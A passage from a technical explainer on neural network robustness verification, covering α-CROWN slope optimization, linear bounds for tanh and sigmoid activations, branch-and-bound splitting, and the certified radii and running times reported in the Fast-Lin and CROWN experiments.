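where L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that CROWN's backward pass produces with the slopes α, x ranges over the ball, and each slope ranges from 0 to 1. (The formula in *Fast and Complete* prints a minimum over α where it needs a maximum.)

In each step, a backward pass computes the bound for the current slopes, and the dual-norm formula gives its minimum over the ball. Automatic differentiation then finds how this minimum changes with each slope. The method moves every slope in the direction that raises this minimum, then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1.

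Every slope tried during the search lies between 0 and 1, so each step produces a valid lower bound. The certificate therefore holds even if the search stops early or doesn't find the best slopes. A poor search doesn't overstate a network's robustness, as a poor attack can, but it does make the certified radius smaller than it could have been.

In the example at ε = 1, only the first neuron's slope matters, because the second neuron uses its upper line. The lower bound is

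g ≥ αz₁ − 0.75(z₂ + 1) + 2.25 = (α − 0.75)x₁ + (α + 0.75)x₂ + 1.5.

The worst x₂ is −1. The worst x₁ is 0 if α is above 0.75, and 2 if α is below it. In both cases the minimum is −|α − 0.75|, so the optimal slope is α = 0.75, where x₁ cancels and the bound is 0.

The derivative of the minimum with respect to α is the value of z₁ at the worst input. If the neuron is off there, lowering the slope helps, and if it is on, raising the slope helps. Starting from CROWN's α = 1 with step sizes of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the search runs as follows:

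| α | Worst input | z₁ at that input | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | (0, −1) | −1 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | (2, −1) | 1 | −0.05 |
| 0.75 | any x₁ from 0 to 2, with x₂ = −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

With a constant step size of 0.2, the slope would alternate between 0.8 and 0.6. Shrinking the steps over time helps because the bound has a kink at its maximum.

The optimal slope happens to equal Fast-Lin's here because the two neurons in this example have equal ranges and opposite weights. In the case with input (−1, 0), a common slope α gives the lower bound −4α, so CROWN's α = 0 is best. Tuning therefore matches the better of the two methods in both cases. It can't close the remaining gap of 0.25 in the first case, because that gap comes from the second neuron's upper line.

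### Different slopes for different bounds

In a network with more than one hidden layer, CROWN uses the first layer's lines to bound each later neuron and again to bound the margin. The slope that is best for one of these bounds may be poor for another. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives a recursion for α-CROWN in which the maximum over α depends on the weighted sum of neurons being bounded, so each sum can have its own best slopes.

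In the deeper example from the Fast-Lin section, p = y₁ − y₂, q = y₁ + y₂ and the margin is ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) + 2. At ε = 1 the p neuron has a range from −P to P and the upper line (p + P)/2, while q is always on. The margin is therefore at least

0.5y₁ + 1.5y₂ + 2 − P/2.

The first layer's slopes affect both the range of p and the final step, which replaces y₁ and y₂ with their lower lines. A slope of 0.75 gives the tightest range for p, because p is the earlier margin without its constant. In the final step, both coefficients are positive, and a slope of 0 is best because it keeps the lower bound of 0 on each ReLU output.

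| First-layer slopes | P | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout (CROWN) | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 throughout (Fast-Lin) | 2.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 throughout | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 for p, then 0 for the margin | 2.25 | 0.875 |

CROWN's rule gives the worst bound here, too low to certify ε = 1. Choosing a separate slope for each neuron gives a much better bound than any of the three uniform choices, though it is still below the true minimum of 2.

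Separate slopes take more memory and time. In a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, the second layer has 2,048 bounds, one lower and one upper per neuron. Giving each bound its own slope for every first-layer neuron would mean tuning about 2.1 million slopes. Lyu and colleagues reduce the work on wide networks by optimizing the neurons of a layer in groups.

### Tuned slopes and linear programming

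The triangle relaxation imposes every lower line αz at once, so for given pre-activation bounds, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the triangle linear program. Xu and colleagues point out that the best slopes give the same bound. This follows from a result by Salman and colleagues, which identifies the slopes with the variables of the program's dual.

Lyu and colleagues proved that if a linear program has only one lower and one upper line per neuron, and uses CROWN's lines in every bound, its optimum equals CROWN's bound. Solving the program therefore gives no tighter bound than CROWN's formula. The triangle program does better only because it has two lower lines for each neuron.

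Tuned slopes can give a tighter bound than a linear program when the program takes its pre-activation bounds from a faster method, as most verifiers did. In the deeper example, a linear program that uses CROWN's range of ±2.5 for p gives a lower bound of 0.75. Tuned slopes narrow the range to ±2.25 and raise the bound to 0.875. LP-Full, which also computes the range of p by linear programming, gives the same bound. Xu and colleagues show that, on a real network, the tuned bound starts far below that of a linear program built on untuned ranges and soon overtakes it.

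With more than one hidden layer, the search over slopes is generally not convex, so gradient ascent may stop at a local optimum. Even so, on MNIST networks Lyu and colleagues came close to the triangle program in much less time. These are average ℓ∞ radii, with times per image on one processor:

| Layers × neurons per layer | CROWN | Tuned slopes | Linear programming | Time, tuned slopes | Time, linear programming |
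|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| 5 × 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |

Tuning raised the radius by about 6% on the five-layer networks and by 31% on the twenty-layer one, presumably because errors from poorly chosen slopes accumulate with depth. But on a six-layer CIFAR network with 2,048 neurons per layer, tuning lowered the average ℓ2 radius from 0.3745 to 0.3723. An implementation can avoid such losses by starting from CROWN's slopes and keeping the best bound found.

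### Slope selection since 2025

α-CROWN is now a standard component of verification software. It underlies α,β-CROWN, which won the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025. That tool also splits unstable neurons into cases and, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes, tunes a second set of parameters β for the splits.

Much of the recent work concerns how to run the search. LeCates and Wu note that the algorithm leaves many choices open and describe the ones they made in Luna, their C++ implementation. Luna starts from CROWN's slopes, tunes separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, and updates the slopes for the hidden neurons' bounds together with those for the output. Because the search optimizes only the output bound, it may loosen a hidden neuron's range, which can make more neurons unstable and weaken later bounds. Luna therefore keeps the tightest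 limits found for each neuron, which is safe because all of them are proved.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the most widely used implementation, on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition. Each tool ran 20 optimization steps. On ordinary processors, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five sets, the same on four and slightly wider on two. The largest improvement was about 10%, on a set of networks that approximate controllers. Both tools optimize the same kind of relaxation, so these differences come from details of the search.

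*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a fixed slope rule as tuning with zero optimization steps, while T steps require T full backward passes. With 20 steps at each of 15 trial radii, a binary search would need 300 optimization steps for one image and one rival class. Some applications still use the fixed rule for this reason. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), which trains networks to choose operating points for electricity grids, uses CROWN's fixed slopes during training to avoid a second optimization inside every training step.

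*SDP-CROWN* (2025) addresses a weakness that better slopes alone don't remove. Pre-activation bounds describe a box of possible values, which in many dimensions is much larger than the ℓ2 ball inside it. The method takes a linear bound valid on the box and raises its constant term as far as the ball allows. This adds one parameter per layer, which the search tunes along with α.

The simple condition on α also makes a certificate easy to check. *Certified but Private* (2026) constructs zero-knowledge proofs of CROWN's bounds, which show another party that the bounds were computed correctly without revealing the private data used. To establish that a neuron's lower line is valid, the proof only has to show that α(α − 1) = 0, which means the slope is 0 or 1. For tuned slopes, it shows that α lies between 0 and 1. For a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, producing the proof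 took 102 seconds and checking it took 4.6 seconds, while running CROWN took 0.22 seconds.

Finding a good family of lines to tune is harder for smooth activation functions. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) proposes one that verified more test cases than α-CROWN, both before and after optimization, though it usually took longer.

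## CROWN for sigmoid, tanh and other activations

Fast-Lin works only for ReLU networks, but CROWN's recursion works for any activation function that two straight lines can enclose between l and u. Zhang and colleagues derived these lines for tanh, arctan and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), all of which are smooth. Recurrent networks in particular depend on sigmoid and tanh.

### Two lines are enough

Suppose a neuron has the activation function σ, and two lines satisfy

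aᴸz + bᴸ ≤ σ(z) ≤ aᵁz + bᵁ  for l ≤ z ≤ u.

As with the ReLU, the sign of the neuron's coefficient v determines which line to use. If v ≥ 0, vσ(z) is at least v(aᴸz + bᴸ), and if v < 0, it is at least v(aᵁz + bᵁ). Either bound is linear in z, so the backward pass can continue to the layer below. The recursion uses only the slopes and constants of the two lines that bound σ, and it computes the bounds l and u as before. Zhang and colleagues assume nonnegative slopes to keep the notation simple, but their theorem extends to negative slopes, which functions such as the sine need.

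Smooth activations such as tanh are curved on every interval, so every neuron adds some error, whereas a stable ReLU is exactly linear and adds none. The error shrinks quickly as the interval narrows. If tanh is convex or concave throughout an interval of width w, well-chosen bounding lines stay within about 0.096w² of it, which is less than 0.004 for a width of 0.2.

### Lines for S-shaped functions

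Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are all convex for negative z and concave for positive z, so the same rules apply to all three. The rules use tangents to the curve and chords that join its two ends.

If l ≥ 0, the function is concave on the whole interval, so its chord lies below the curve and its tangents lie above it. The chord is therefore the lower line, and a tangent at any point between l and u can be the upper line. If u ≤ 0, the function is convex, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent can be the lower line. The ReLU follows the same convex pattern, with the chord as the upper line and lower lines αz that touch the graph at its kink. Zhang and colleagues note that leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus fit into CROWN in a similar way.

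If l < 0 < u, the curvature changes inside the interval, and the chord may cross the curve. The upper line then starts at the left end of the curve, (l, σ(l)), and touches the curve at a point t ≥ 0, where

σ′(t) = (σ(t) − σ(l))/(t − l).

This line is an upper bound on both sides of zero. For positive z, the curve is concave and the line is tangent to it, so the line lies above the curve. For negative z, the curve is convex and lies below the chord from (l, σ(l)) to (0, σ(0)). The line meets that chord at l and is at least as high at 0, so it lies above the chord and therefore above the curve.

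When t is greater than u, the chord from the left end of the curve to the right end can serve as the upper line. The slope of a chord from the left end to a point on the curve increases until that point reaches t. The chord to the right end is therefore steeper than the chord to any earlier point, so it lies above the whole curve.

Similarly, the lower line passes through the right end, (u, σ(u)), and is tangent to the curve at a point t ≤ 0. If t < l, the chord is the lower line instead.

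### Tanh on two intervals

On [0, 2], tanh rises from 0 to 0.964, so the chord is 0.482z. The tangent at the midpoint is

0.762 + 0.420(z − 1) = 0.342 + 0.420z.

The chord is furthest below the curve at z ≈ 0.91, where the gap is 0.283. The tangent is furthest above it at z = 0, where the gap is 0.342. At z = 2 the tangent reaches 1.18, although tanh never exceeds 1.

The midpoint is a natural choice because it minimizes the area under the upper line. That area is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, and no valid upper line can be lower there than the curve. The tangent parallel to the chord, which touches the curve at z ≈ 0.91, reduces the largest gap between the upper line and the curve from 0.342 to 0.283 but slightly increases the area.

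The two-neuron network shows how the lines work together. Replace its ReLUs with tanh and take the margin

g = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) + 0.9,

with z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and input (1, 0) as before. At ε = 0.5 both neurons range over [0, 2]. The first gets the chord and the second gets the midpoint tangent:

g ≥ 0.482z₁ − (0.342 + 0.420z₂) + 0.9 = 0.062x₁ + 0.902x₂ + 0.558.

The minimum over the ball is 0.138, at (0.5, −0.5), so CROWN certifies ε = 0.5. This is also the true minimum, because z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 at that point and both lines touch the curve there. The parallel tangent would give 0.135. Interval arithmetic gives −0.064, which is negative and therefore cannot certify ε = 0.5.

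The interval [−1, 2] spans zero. The upper line is the tangent at a point t, chosen so that the line meets the tanh curve at z = −1. A binary search finds t. The tangent at 1 passes 0.683 above the curve at z = −1, so t must be smaller. The tangent at 0.25 passes 0.169 below it, so t must be larger. The search converges to t ≈ 0.458. An implementation can stop early and remain sound if it uses the smallest point tried so far whose tangent lies above the curve at z = −1.

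For the lower line, a similar search finds a tangent point at −0.770.

| Interval | Line | Formula | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | lower | 0.482z | 0.283, at z ≈ 0.91 |
| [0, 2] | upper | 0.342 + 0.420z | 0.342, at z = 0 |
| [−1, 2] | lower | −0.199 + 0.582z | 0.398, at z ≈ 0.77 |
| [−1, 2] | upper | 0.055 + 0.816z | 0.723, at z = 2 |

The lower line's tangent point depends only on u. If the interval were [−0.5, 2], the point −0.770 would lie outside it, so CROWN would use the chord, which has slope 0.570.

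The upper line on [−1, 2] is very loose near z = 2. The tangent at any point from 0.458 to 2 is also a valid upper line, and the tangent at 1 has a maximum gap of 0.683. Lyu and colleagues tune the tangent point by gradient methods, as they do the ReLU's lower slope.

CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds on ReLU networks but use different lines for sigmoid and tanh, and neither set of lines is better for every network. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared the two on eight MNIST networks with 100 images each. CROWN verified more images than DeepPoly on all four sigmoid networks, for example 53 against 30 on one with six layers of 100 neurons. It verified fewer on two of the four tanh networks, with 18 against 38 on one and 24 against 39 on the other.

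### Quadratic bounds

A parabola can follow a bent function more closely than a line can. Zhang and colleagues therefore also describe CROWN-Quad, which adds a term ηz² to the bounds on the activation function. For an unstable ReLU, one valid lower bound of this kind is

z(z − l)/(u − l),

which meets the ReLU at l, 0 and u. On [−2, 2] the area between this parabola and the ReLU is 2/3, whereas every line αz leaves an area of 2. If the quantity to bound is just ReLU(z) on that interval, CROWN's rule picks the slope 1 and gives a lower bound of −2. The parabola gives −0.25, and the true minimum is 0.

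With quadratic terms, the bound on the margin is a quadratic function of the outputs of the layer below. Its minimum over the ball no longer has a simple formula and can be hard to find if the function curves downwards in some directions. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues make the problem convex by using parabolas that open upwards for neurons with positive coefficients and straight upper lines for neurons with negative ones. Projected gradient descent then usually converges within a few steps.

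This works well with one hidden layer, where the quadratic function depends directly on the input. With more layers, the function contains products of hidden neurons' outputs, and CROWN's rule of choosing a line by the sign of one coefficient doesn't apply to products. Replacing the outputs with more parabolas would also raise the degree from two to four. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping at the second-to-last hidden layer and minimizing over the intervals of its neurons' outputs. However, this discards the connection between those neurons and the input, much as interval arithmetic does.

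The experiments use CROWN-Quad only on small ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where it and ordinary CROWN certified the largest radii among the fast methods. With the same pre-activation bounds, CROWN-Quad can never beat the triangle linear program on such a network, because a parabola below the ReLU is never above the lower edge of the triangle.

### Certified radii for tanh, sigmoid and arctan

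Zhang and colleagues trained networks with the three smooth functions and adjusted the training to reach accuracy similar to that of their ReLU networks. The sigmoid networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were much less accurate than the others, so the comparison leaves them out. These are the average certified radii for random target classes:

| Network | Norm | Tanh | Sigmoid | Arctan |
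|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 1,024 | ℓ1 | 2.484 | 2.942 | 2.332 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.273 | 0.445 | 0.303 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.0118 | 0.0212 | 0.0136 |
| CIFAR-10, five hidden layers of 2,048 | ℓ1 | 0.441 | – | 0.462 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0254 | – | 0.0252 |
| | ℓ∞ | 0.00055 | – | 0.00055 |

The paper's appendix lists the same MNIST figures under a network with one more layer. The appendix label seems to be wrong, since the running times are close to those of the ReLU network with two hidden layers.

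All the radii in the table are smaller than those of the corresponding ReLU networks, but this doesn't show that smooth functions make a network less robust. The networks have different weights, and without exact radii there is no way to separate a fragile network from a loose bound. The gap between tanh and sigmoid doesn't come from the shape of the functions either. Since

sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2),

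anyone can rewrite a sigmoid network as a tanh network with rescaled weights and biases. Chords and tangents rescale in the same way, so CROWN certifies the same radius for both versions. The larger radii of the sigmoid networks must therefore come from the weights that training produced.

The smooth functions add little computation. With them, CROWN took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per MNIST image and 58 to 90 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single processor core. This is 28% to 40% longer than with ReLU on MNIST and 16% to 25% longer on CIFAR-10.

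### From activation functions to whole programs

Many networks contain more than weighted sums and activation functions. Transformers, for example, also multiply and divide computed values. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended CROWN to any computation that consists of a graph of basic operations. Each operation needs only its own rule for passing linear bounds back to its inputs. If a value feeds several later operations, the algorithm adds the coefficients from all of them before moving further back. Xu and colleagues proved the method sound and released it as the software library auto_LiRPA.

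A product xy needs planes instead of lines. If x ≥ x₁ and y ≥ y₁, then (x − x₁)(y − y₁) is never negative, and multiplying out gives the lower plane

xy ≥ y₁x + x₁y − x₁y₁.

The upper limits of x and y give a second lower plane in the same way. For x between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3, the two planes are x and 3x + 2y − 6. Any weighted average of them is also a valid lower bound, so Shi and colleagues introduced a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets the weighting, which a verifier can tune like the lower slope α.

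Xu and colleagues tested the library on a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where an attacker may replace words with synonyms. The network correctly classified 82.0% of the test sentences. With at most one replacement, linear bounds verified 65.0% and interval arithmetic only 0.6%. With up to six replacements, linear bounds verified 38.7%. But they verified no sentences for an ordinarily trained recurrent network (an LSTM).

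Bounding a complicated function by combining bounds on simpler ones can give loose results, because each step adds error. One example is the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), which engineers need to bound when they certify neural controllers. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) derives bounding lines for this bell-shaped function directly, instead of combining lines for tanh and for the square. The sigmoid's derivative has a similar shape. According to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, it is concave for z between about −1.32 and 1.32 and convex outside that range, so chords and tangents again provide the lines.

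### Finding lines automatically

Deriving lines by hand for every new function takes effort. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* describes SLiR, a method that starts from a slope m and shifts the line until it is valid. For an upper line, the required constant is

b(m) = max over z from l to u of (σ(z) − mz),

and the minimum gives the constant for a lower line. The extremes can occur only at l, at u or where σ′(z) = m. For tanh on [−1, 2] with m = 0.5, the slope condition holds at z ≈ ±0.88, and the resulting lines are 0.5z ± 0.266. If there is no formula for these points, SLiR encloses the function between piecewise linear curves once and uses those instead. Every slope then yields a valid line, so gradient methods can tune it.

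SLiR barely improved on α-CROWN for tanh and sigmoid networks. After tuning, SLiR verified 21 images and α-CROWN 20 on the tanh networks, and both verified 33 on the sigmoid networks. The gains were much larger for functions that α-CROWN has to build from simpler ones. On MNIST networks with the activation function Mish, z·tanh(ln(1 + eᶻ)), SLiR verified 66 images and α-CROWN 6.

### Splitting smooth functions

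Even well-chosen lines are loose on a wide interval, so verifiers split intervals and treat the parts separately. Splitting an unstable ReLU at zero makes it exactly linear on each part, but a smooth function stays curved, so splitting only reduces the error. For tanh, splitting [−1, 2] at zero lowers the largest gap from 0.723 to 0.342.

GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, applies such splits to general functions. Before verification starts, it computes good splitting points for many possible intervals and stores them in a table. The best point is the one that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on the two parts. To choose a neuron, it uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound. Shi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 images that CROWN alone had failed to verify at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Each network had four layers of 100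 neurons, and the figures are verified images out of 100:

| Activation function | Tuned lines, no splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 60 |
| GELU | 44 | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from how neurons were chosen for splitting. On the sine network, a simpler rule that always split intervals in the middle verified 9 images. Choosing neurons by the new estimate raised the number to 56, and the precomputed splitting points added 4 more.

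GenBaB also improved the results on vision transformers, in one case from 3 verified images to 72. It already verified 70 when it split only that network's ReLUs, so splitting other functions added little. Splitting them helped somewhat more on a benchmark for planning the output of power stations, which involves sines, squares and products. GenBaB verified all 22 instances that had no known counterexample, compared with 21 when it split only ReLUs and 16 without splitting.

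The auto_LiRPA documentation now lists GenBaB as a supported algorithm. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the same kind of relaxation to verify feedback systems, in which a network's output affects its later inputs.

### Linear bounds for general optimization

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) turned linear bound propagation into a solver for nonlinear optimization problems, which involve minimizing a function subject to constraints and need not include a neural network. GEAR bounds a convex or concave function with its chord and the tangent parallel to it. It also has direct rules for quotients, powers and trigonometric functions.

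Constraints require an extra step, because a bound on the objective over a whole box also covers points that the constraints forbid. For example, suppose we minimize x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ ½. Without the constraint, the lower bound on x is 0. GEAR adds a nonnegative multiple of ½ − x to the objective. This added term is never positive at a permitted point, so the sum is still a lower bound on x there. With a multiple of 1, the sum is ½ everywhere, which is the exact minimum.

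GEAR solved 421 of 505 benchmark problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi, the best of the six established global solvers in the test. It solved 16 problems that none of the six could, all of them with exponential, logarithmic or trigonometric terms. It solved none with more than 1,000 variables, and the established solvers remained stronger on large structured problems such as water networks.

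## Certified radii and running times in the 2018 experiments

On the two-neuron example, Fast-Lin certified 89% of the exact radius, CROWN 81% and Fast-Lip 67%. Certified radii fall further short of the exact values on trained networks. On the small MNIST networks for which Reluplex could find the exact answer, Fast-Lin's average radius was between 29% and 46% of the exact average.

### Networks, images and baselines

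Weng and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each size they tried 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. Two of the MNIST networks had only 20 neurons per hidden layer, so that Reluplex could handle them. The other six were much larger:

| Images | Hidden layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Hidden neurons in total |
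|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2,048 | 10,240 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1,024 | 6,144 |

Both papers also count the output layer, so the network they label 6 × [2048] has five hidden layers. (Weng and colleagues slip once and give the third MNIST network 4,096 hidden neurons.)

Every reported radius is an average over 100 test images, excluding images that the network misclassified. For each image, Weng and colleagues computed the radius in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms against three rival classes: the runner-up, the least likely class and a random class. Zhang and colleagues reused the large networks, the images and the random rival classes for CROWN, so the radii in the two papers are directly comparable.

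The baselines were Reluplex, LP, LP-Full, the product of layer norms, CLEVER and two attacks. Weng and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 3,000 iterations in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and the EAD attack for 2,000 iterations in the ℓ1 norm.

Weng and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. They wrote their own methods in Python and solved the linear programs with Gurobi, a fast commercial solver. Zhang and colleagues re-timed Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip on a newer Intel processor with the same clock speed. On the network with 10,240 neurons, Fast-Lin's time for the ℓ∞ norm fell from 37 to 28 seconds, so times from the two papers are not directly comparable.

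### Small networks with exact radii

These are the average ℓ∞ radii for the two networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer:

| Hidden layers | Rival class | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | LP-Full | Reluplex (exact) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runner-up | 0.0167 | 0.0191 | 0.0197 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 |
| 1 | random | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 1 | least likely | 0.0398 | 0.0448 | 0.0462 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 |
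| 2 | runner-up | 0.0094 | 0.0158 | 0.0171 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 |
| 2 | random | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 | least likely | 0.0196 | 0.0304 | 0.0326 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 |

Weng and colleagues say in their abstract that the gap to the exact distortion is a factor of 2 to 3. This is true of Fast-Lin in five of the six rows, and the factor in the last row is 3.4. It is true of Fast-Lip only with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the exact average is 4.5 to 5.3 times Fast-Lip's average.

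LP-Full, which uses the full triangle around each ReLU instead of Fast-Lin's parallel lines, certifies radii only 3% to 8% larger. The parallel lines therefore account for very little of the loss in certified radius. Most of it comes from enclosing each neuron separately.

The attack came much closer to the exact radius, with an average distortion 4% to 19% above it. Tjeng and colleagues later used mixed-integer programming to compute exact radii for the same two networks in all three norms. They confirmed that the best certified ℓ∞ radius was less than half the exact one, and found a wider gap for the deeper network.

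Weng and colleagues also report that their algorithms are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. This is a cautious claim, since the smallest ratio in their measurements is about 12,000. With one hidden layer, Reluplex averaged between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image, depending on the rival class, while Fast-Lin took about 3 milliseconds. With two hidden layers, Reluplex took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours and Fast-Lin 6 to 7 milliseconds, a ratio of 3 to 7 million. The 20 extra neurons increased Reluplex's time by a factor of more than 100 and roughly doubled Fast-Lin's. For random rival classes, Reluplex averaged 11.6 hours per image with two hidden layers, so 100 images would need 48 days of processor time.

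### Comparison with linear programming

LP and Fast-Lin both produce lower bounds, so their times and radii are easier to compare. According to the abstract, the new bounds for larger networks are within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%, and are computed 33 to 14,000 times faster. But the 35% and 14,000 figures come from the networks with 20 neurons per layer, where the comparison is with LP-Full. LP-Full was too slow for any of the large networks, and LP finished on only two of them. On those two, the better of the Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip bounds was 9% to 17% below the LP bound in 17 of 20 comparisons and above it in the other three. The speedup ranged from 33 to 3,305 times.

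These are the results for random rival classes on those two networks, with CROWN's radii added from the later paper:

| Hidden layers | Norm | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CROWN | LP | Time, Fast-Lin | Time, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ∞ | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 0.0339 | 0.16 s | 21 s |
| 1 | ℓ2 | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.752 | 0.13 s | 195 s |
| 1 | ℓ1 | 5.10 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.47 | 0.14 s | 48 s |
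| 2 | ℓ∞ | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 0.0243 | 1.1 s | 53 s |
| 2 | ℓ2 | 0.270 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.91 s | 714 s |
| 2 | ℓ1 | 2.26 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 2.92 | 0.86 s | 109 s |

The largest speedups are in the ℓ2 norm, for which LP needs a slower kind of solver.

The 35% figure also comes from the ℓ2 norm, and it is less reliable than it looks. With one hidden layer, LP and LP-Full should agree, because both use exact ranges for the first layer's neurons. They agree to four decimal places in the ℓ∞ norm, but in the ℓ2 norm LP-Full's average on the 20-neuron network is 0.918 and LP's is 0.756. Weng and colleagues do not explain the difference, though perhaps the two programs constrained the input differently. Measured against LP, Fast-Lin's ℓ2 shortfall on the small networks is 13% to 19%.

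### How a cheaper method can beat a linear program

At a given ε, Fast-Lin's bound cannot be tighter than LP's, because LP uses the ranges that Fast-Lin computes. Weng and colleagues certified a larger radius than LP on a large network in only three cases, all with Fast-Lip, in the ℓ1 norm, on networks with one hidden layer. Fast-Lip bounds the slope of the margin and does not use linear bounds for that step, so its errors differ from LP's.

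A small example shows how this can help. Take the margin

g = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

at the input (0, 0), with an ℓ1 ball of radius ε. An attacker has to divide the budget ε between the two inputs, so the margin is never below 1 − ε, and the exact radius is 1. Both neurons range from −ε to ε, and the top side of each triangle is (xᵢ + ε)/2. In the linear program, the two outputs can therefore add up to

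(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε,

which reaches 1.5ε in the ball. At the point (ε, 0), for example, the second neuron outputs 0 but its triangle allows ε/2. The program certifies a radius of only 2/3. Fast-Lip needs the largest derivative in absolute value, which is 1, and certifies the exact radius. In an ℓ∞ ball the attacker can raise both inputs by ε at once, and the two methods agree on the exact radius of 0.5.

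On the network with two hidden layers, CROWN's radii are 0.6% to 6.4% larger than LP's across all three norms and all three rival classes. As with tuned slopes, the likely explanation is that CROWN has narrower ranges in the second layer, where LP relies on Fast-Lin's. With one hidden layer, every method has the same exact ranges, and CROWN's radii are smaller than LP's in all nine cases, though its ℓ∞ radii are within about 1% of LP's.

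### The largest networks

Weng and colleagues describe their methods as handling networks of up to 7 layers with more than 10,000 neurons, but no single network in the experiments reaches both figures. The deepest has 6,144 hidden neurons, and the one with 10,240 has five hidden layers.

On the network with 10,240 neurons, Fast-Lin took about 37 seconds per image for the ℓ∞ norm and about a minute for ℓ1 and ℓ2. These times include the whole binary search. Fast-Lip took between 65 and 126 seconds. On the newer processor, CROWN took about 49 seconds for ℓ∞ and 66 to 73 seconds for ℓ1 and ℓ2. Fast-Lin took 11 to 18 seconds on the deepest network, which has narrower layers.

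These times fit the operation count in the Fast-Lin section, by which doubling the depth makes the computation take about four times as long. With 1,024 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin took 2.25 seconds on an MNIST network with three hidden layers and 10.6 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network with six, 4.7 times as long. Part of the excess may come from the CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST images.

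### CROWN's gain over Fast-Lin

CROWN's adaptive lower slopes increased the average radius on every large network. The table gives the increase for random rival classes and the ratio of the running times on the same processor:

| Hidden layers × neurons | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | CROWN's time ÷ Fast-Lin's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,024 | 7.6% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 0.9 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 1.7–1.8 |
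| 3 × 1,024 | 19.4% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 2.0–2.3 |
| 4 × 2,048 | 23.9% | 24.5% | 24.7% | 1.6–1.9 |
| 5 × 2,048 | 26.4% | 27.0% | 26.7% | 1.8 |
| 6 × 1,024 | 26.1% | 26.3% | 26.1% | 1.7–1.9 |

The norm makes almost no difference to the gain, which rises with depth and levels off at around 26%. The rise makes sense because a tighter range in one layer narrows the bands in the next. But the table can't isolate the effect of depth, since it has only one trained network of each size and the deeper networks also use different images and widths. The gain also varies slightly with the rival class. On the network with 10,240 neurons, the ℓ∞ gain was 25% against the runner-up and 28% against the least likely class.

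Zhang and colleagues state that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, though their own measurements slightly exceed this on the MNIST network with three hidden layers. Fast-Lin cannot use extra time to certify a larger radius, so a 26% gain in radius for less than double the time is worthwhile.

### Where Fast-Lip kept up

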